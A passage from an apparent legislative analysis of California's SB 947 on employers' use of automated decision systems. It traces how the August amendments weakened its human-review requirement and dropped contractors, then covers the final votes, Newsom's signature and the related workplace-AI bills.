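The California Manufacturers & Technology Association accepted that a manager could investigate one case in a small workforce, but objected that a factory with thousands of workers would have to repeat work its software had already done on routine attendance and productivity flags. The Chamber went further and claimed that employers could never use a system for personnel purposes without independently corroborating "every single output". This was an exaggeration, since by then the duty applied only to discipline, termination or deactivation decisions that rested primarily on an ADS. But the Chamber was right that there is a real difficulty when supervisors cannot watch a site, because the software's own records may be the only evidence.

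Business groups also wanted independent contractors removed from the bill, arguing that a platform might need to cut off a fraudster or a seller of counterfeit goods before anyone could investigate. A short suspension followed by a prompt review would have dealt with the urgent cases that do occur. Removing all contractors also left couriers unprotected when software flagged them by mistake.

Opponents feared that giving workers the corroborating evidence would expose witnesses. The Judiciary Committee's staff answered that nothing in the bill required employers to reveal confidential communications. That answer was too confident, because the June text entitled workers to any "corroborating or supporting information" behind the decision and listed witness interviews as an example. Anonymizing personal data, as the bill required, would not always have hidden who gave a statement.

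### The rewrite of 21 August

On 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the 2 July text unchanged. Eight days later the Assembly rewrote much of the bill on the floor. No committee held a hearing on the new version before the final votes.

The rewrite removed contractors from the bill, along with "deactivation", which the Judiciary Committee had understood to mean ending a relationship with a contractor. It also deleted what remained of the ban on predictive analysis, replaced copies of data with a description, let the Labor Commissioner decide whether to enforce the law, and moved the operative date to 1 July 2027.

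The same amendment made the most important change to the review. Until 21 August, the bill required the employer to direct a reviewer "to conduct an independent investigation". Afterwards, it required the employer to direct a human to corroborate the decision, and the human could use the system's own data to do so. This removed the minimum that the Judiciary Committee's staff had described in June, when they thought an employer would need at least one piece of evidence besides the system's output. They had not considered this a great burden when someone's livelihood was at stake.

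A few changes helped workers. The Assembly added the clause that shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that the employer used an ADS. It also dropped a limit of one data request a year and clarified that complying with SB 947's notice rules does not excuse an employer from disclosing quotas.

The official analyses do not explain any of these changes. The Senate's analysis of 30 August lists eight changes made by the Assembly, including the loss of contractors and the later operative date. The list omits the weaker review, the burden shift and the commissioner's new discretion, although all three appear in the analysis's description of the bill. The analysis also still quotes McNerney as saying that SB 947 required "independent verification" and banned predictive analysis, so a senator who read only the list and McNerney's statement would have misunderstood the bill.

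Several of the changes match earlier complaints closely enough to suggest concessions:

- Letting reviewers use the system's own data answers the objection that employers would have to repeat the software's work, or would have no other evidence.
- Replacing copies with a description answers the Chamber's protest in April against handing over raw data and the output of proprietary systems.
- The later operative date gives local governments more time, after they complained about the timetable and the cost of changing their systems.
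- Removing contractors and making enforcement optional should reduce the workload that the commissioner's office had warned about.

The burden shift favours workers, so it needs a different explanation. In June the Judiciary Committee's staff had noted that it was somewhat unclear how anyone would prove that a decision rested "solely" or "primarily" on software. Requiring the employer to prove its case partly solves that problem. Supporters may also have asked for the shift in return for accepting a weaker review, but that is a guess.

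### The final votes and the signature

The Assembly passed the rewritten bill on 30 August by 53 votes to 14. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 28 to 10, which sent the bill to Newsom.

The Senate had passed a much stronger version in May with one more vote in favour and one fewer against, so the cuts did not win the bill any extra support there. They may have mattered more in the Assembly, where 13 of the 80 members did not vote on the final text. They may also have been meant to persuade Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier version, to sign the bill.

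Unions also gave Newsom a political reason to sign at least one of their AI bills by linking the bills to their support for him if he ran for president. It is hard to say how much this influenced him, because by September the bill had also lost the provisions he had criticized most directly. He received it on 9 September and signed it on 30 September.

### The companion bills

Newsom signed three related bills the same day. Like SB 947, each had covered more in an earlier draft:

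- **SB 951**, by Senator Reyes, would at one stage have required at least 90 days' notice before technology displaced workers. The signed law adds information about AI to the notices that employers give before mass layoffs.
- **AB 1331**, by Elhawary, would have barred employers from monitoring workers in employee-only areas and during off-duty hours. It was on the Senate's inactive list in early August. Xinhua described the signed law as a limit on surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
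- **AB 1883**, by Bryan, began as a wider limit on workplace surveillance tools. As signed, it covers tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system.

Other bills never reached Newsom. AB 1898 would have required employers to tell workers about AI tools used for employment decisions or surveillance, and was the closest successor to SB 7's requirement of notice before use. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it back, along with AB 2027, which would have prevented employers from using workers' personal information to train AI to replace them. AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions in employment and other fields, stalled in the Senate.

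### How far SB 947 answered the veto message

SB 947 fully met the objection about notices. Under the signed law, a restaurant can run a scheduling app without telling anyone, and owes a notice only if it disciplines or dismisses someone mainly because of an automated decision system.

**Broad restrictions.** The legislature also met the objection about customer ratings, but not until June. A hotel, for example, may now base bonuses on ratings, or discipline a receptionist over them if a human corroborates the decision. Newsom had suggested a law aimed at unfair uses of reviews. SB 947 only partly does this, because the human check may rely on the same reviews.

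Opponents still called SB 947 too broad after the August cuts. It does use SB 7's definition of an automated decision system (ADS), but far fewer decisions trigger its main duties.

Some of the cuts had little to do with the veto message. Newsom did not object to covering contractors. He listed deactivation among his concerns and noted that the privacy regulations would help contractors as well as employees. He could not have objected to private lawsuits, since SB 7 did not allow them. The loss of protection for gig workers, probably the largest cut, therefore looks more like a concession to business groups than a response to the veto.

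**Existing rules.** SB 947 did not meet this objection. Newsom signed it three months before the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions were due to bind employers, so nobody could yet assess how well those rules worked. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had warned in August that it was unclear how the two sets of rules would interact. Moving SB 947's operative date to July 2027 gives the state six months to observe the privacy rules alone, and the legislature could still amend the act in that time. But the state will learn little about counties, school districts and small businesses in those months, because the privacy rules generally do not apply to them.
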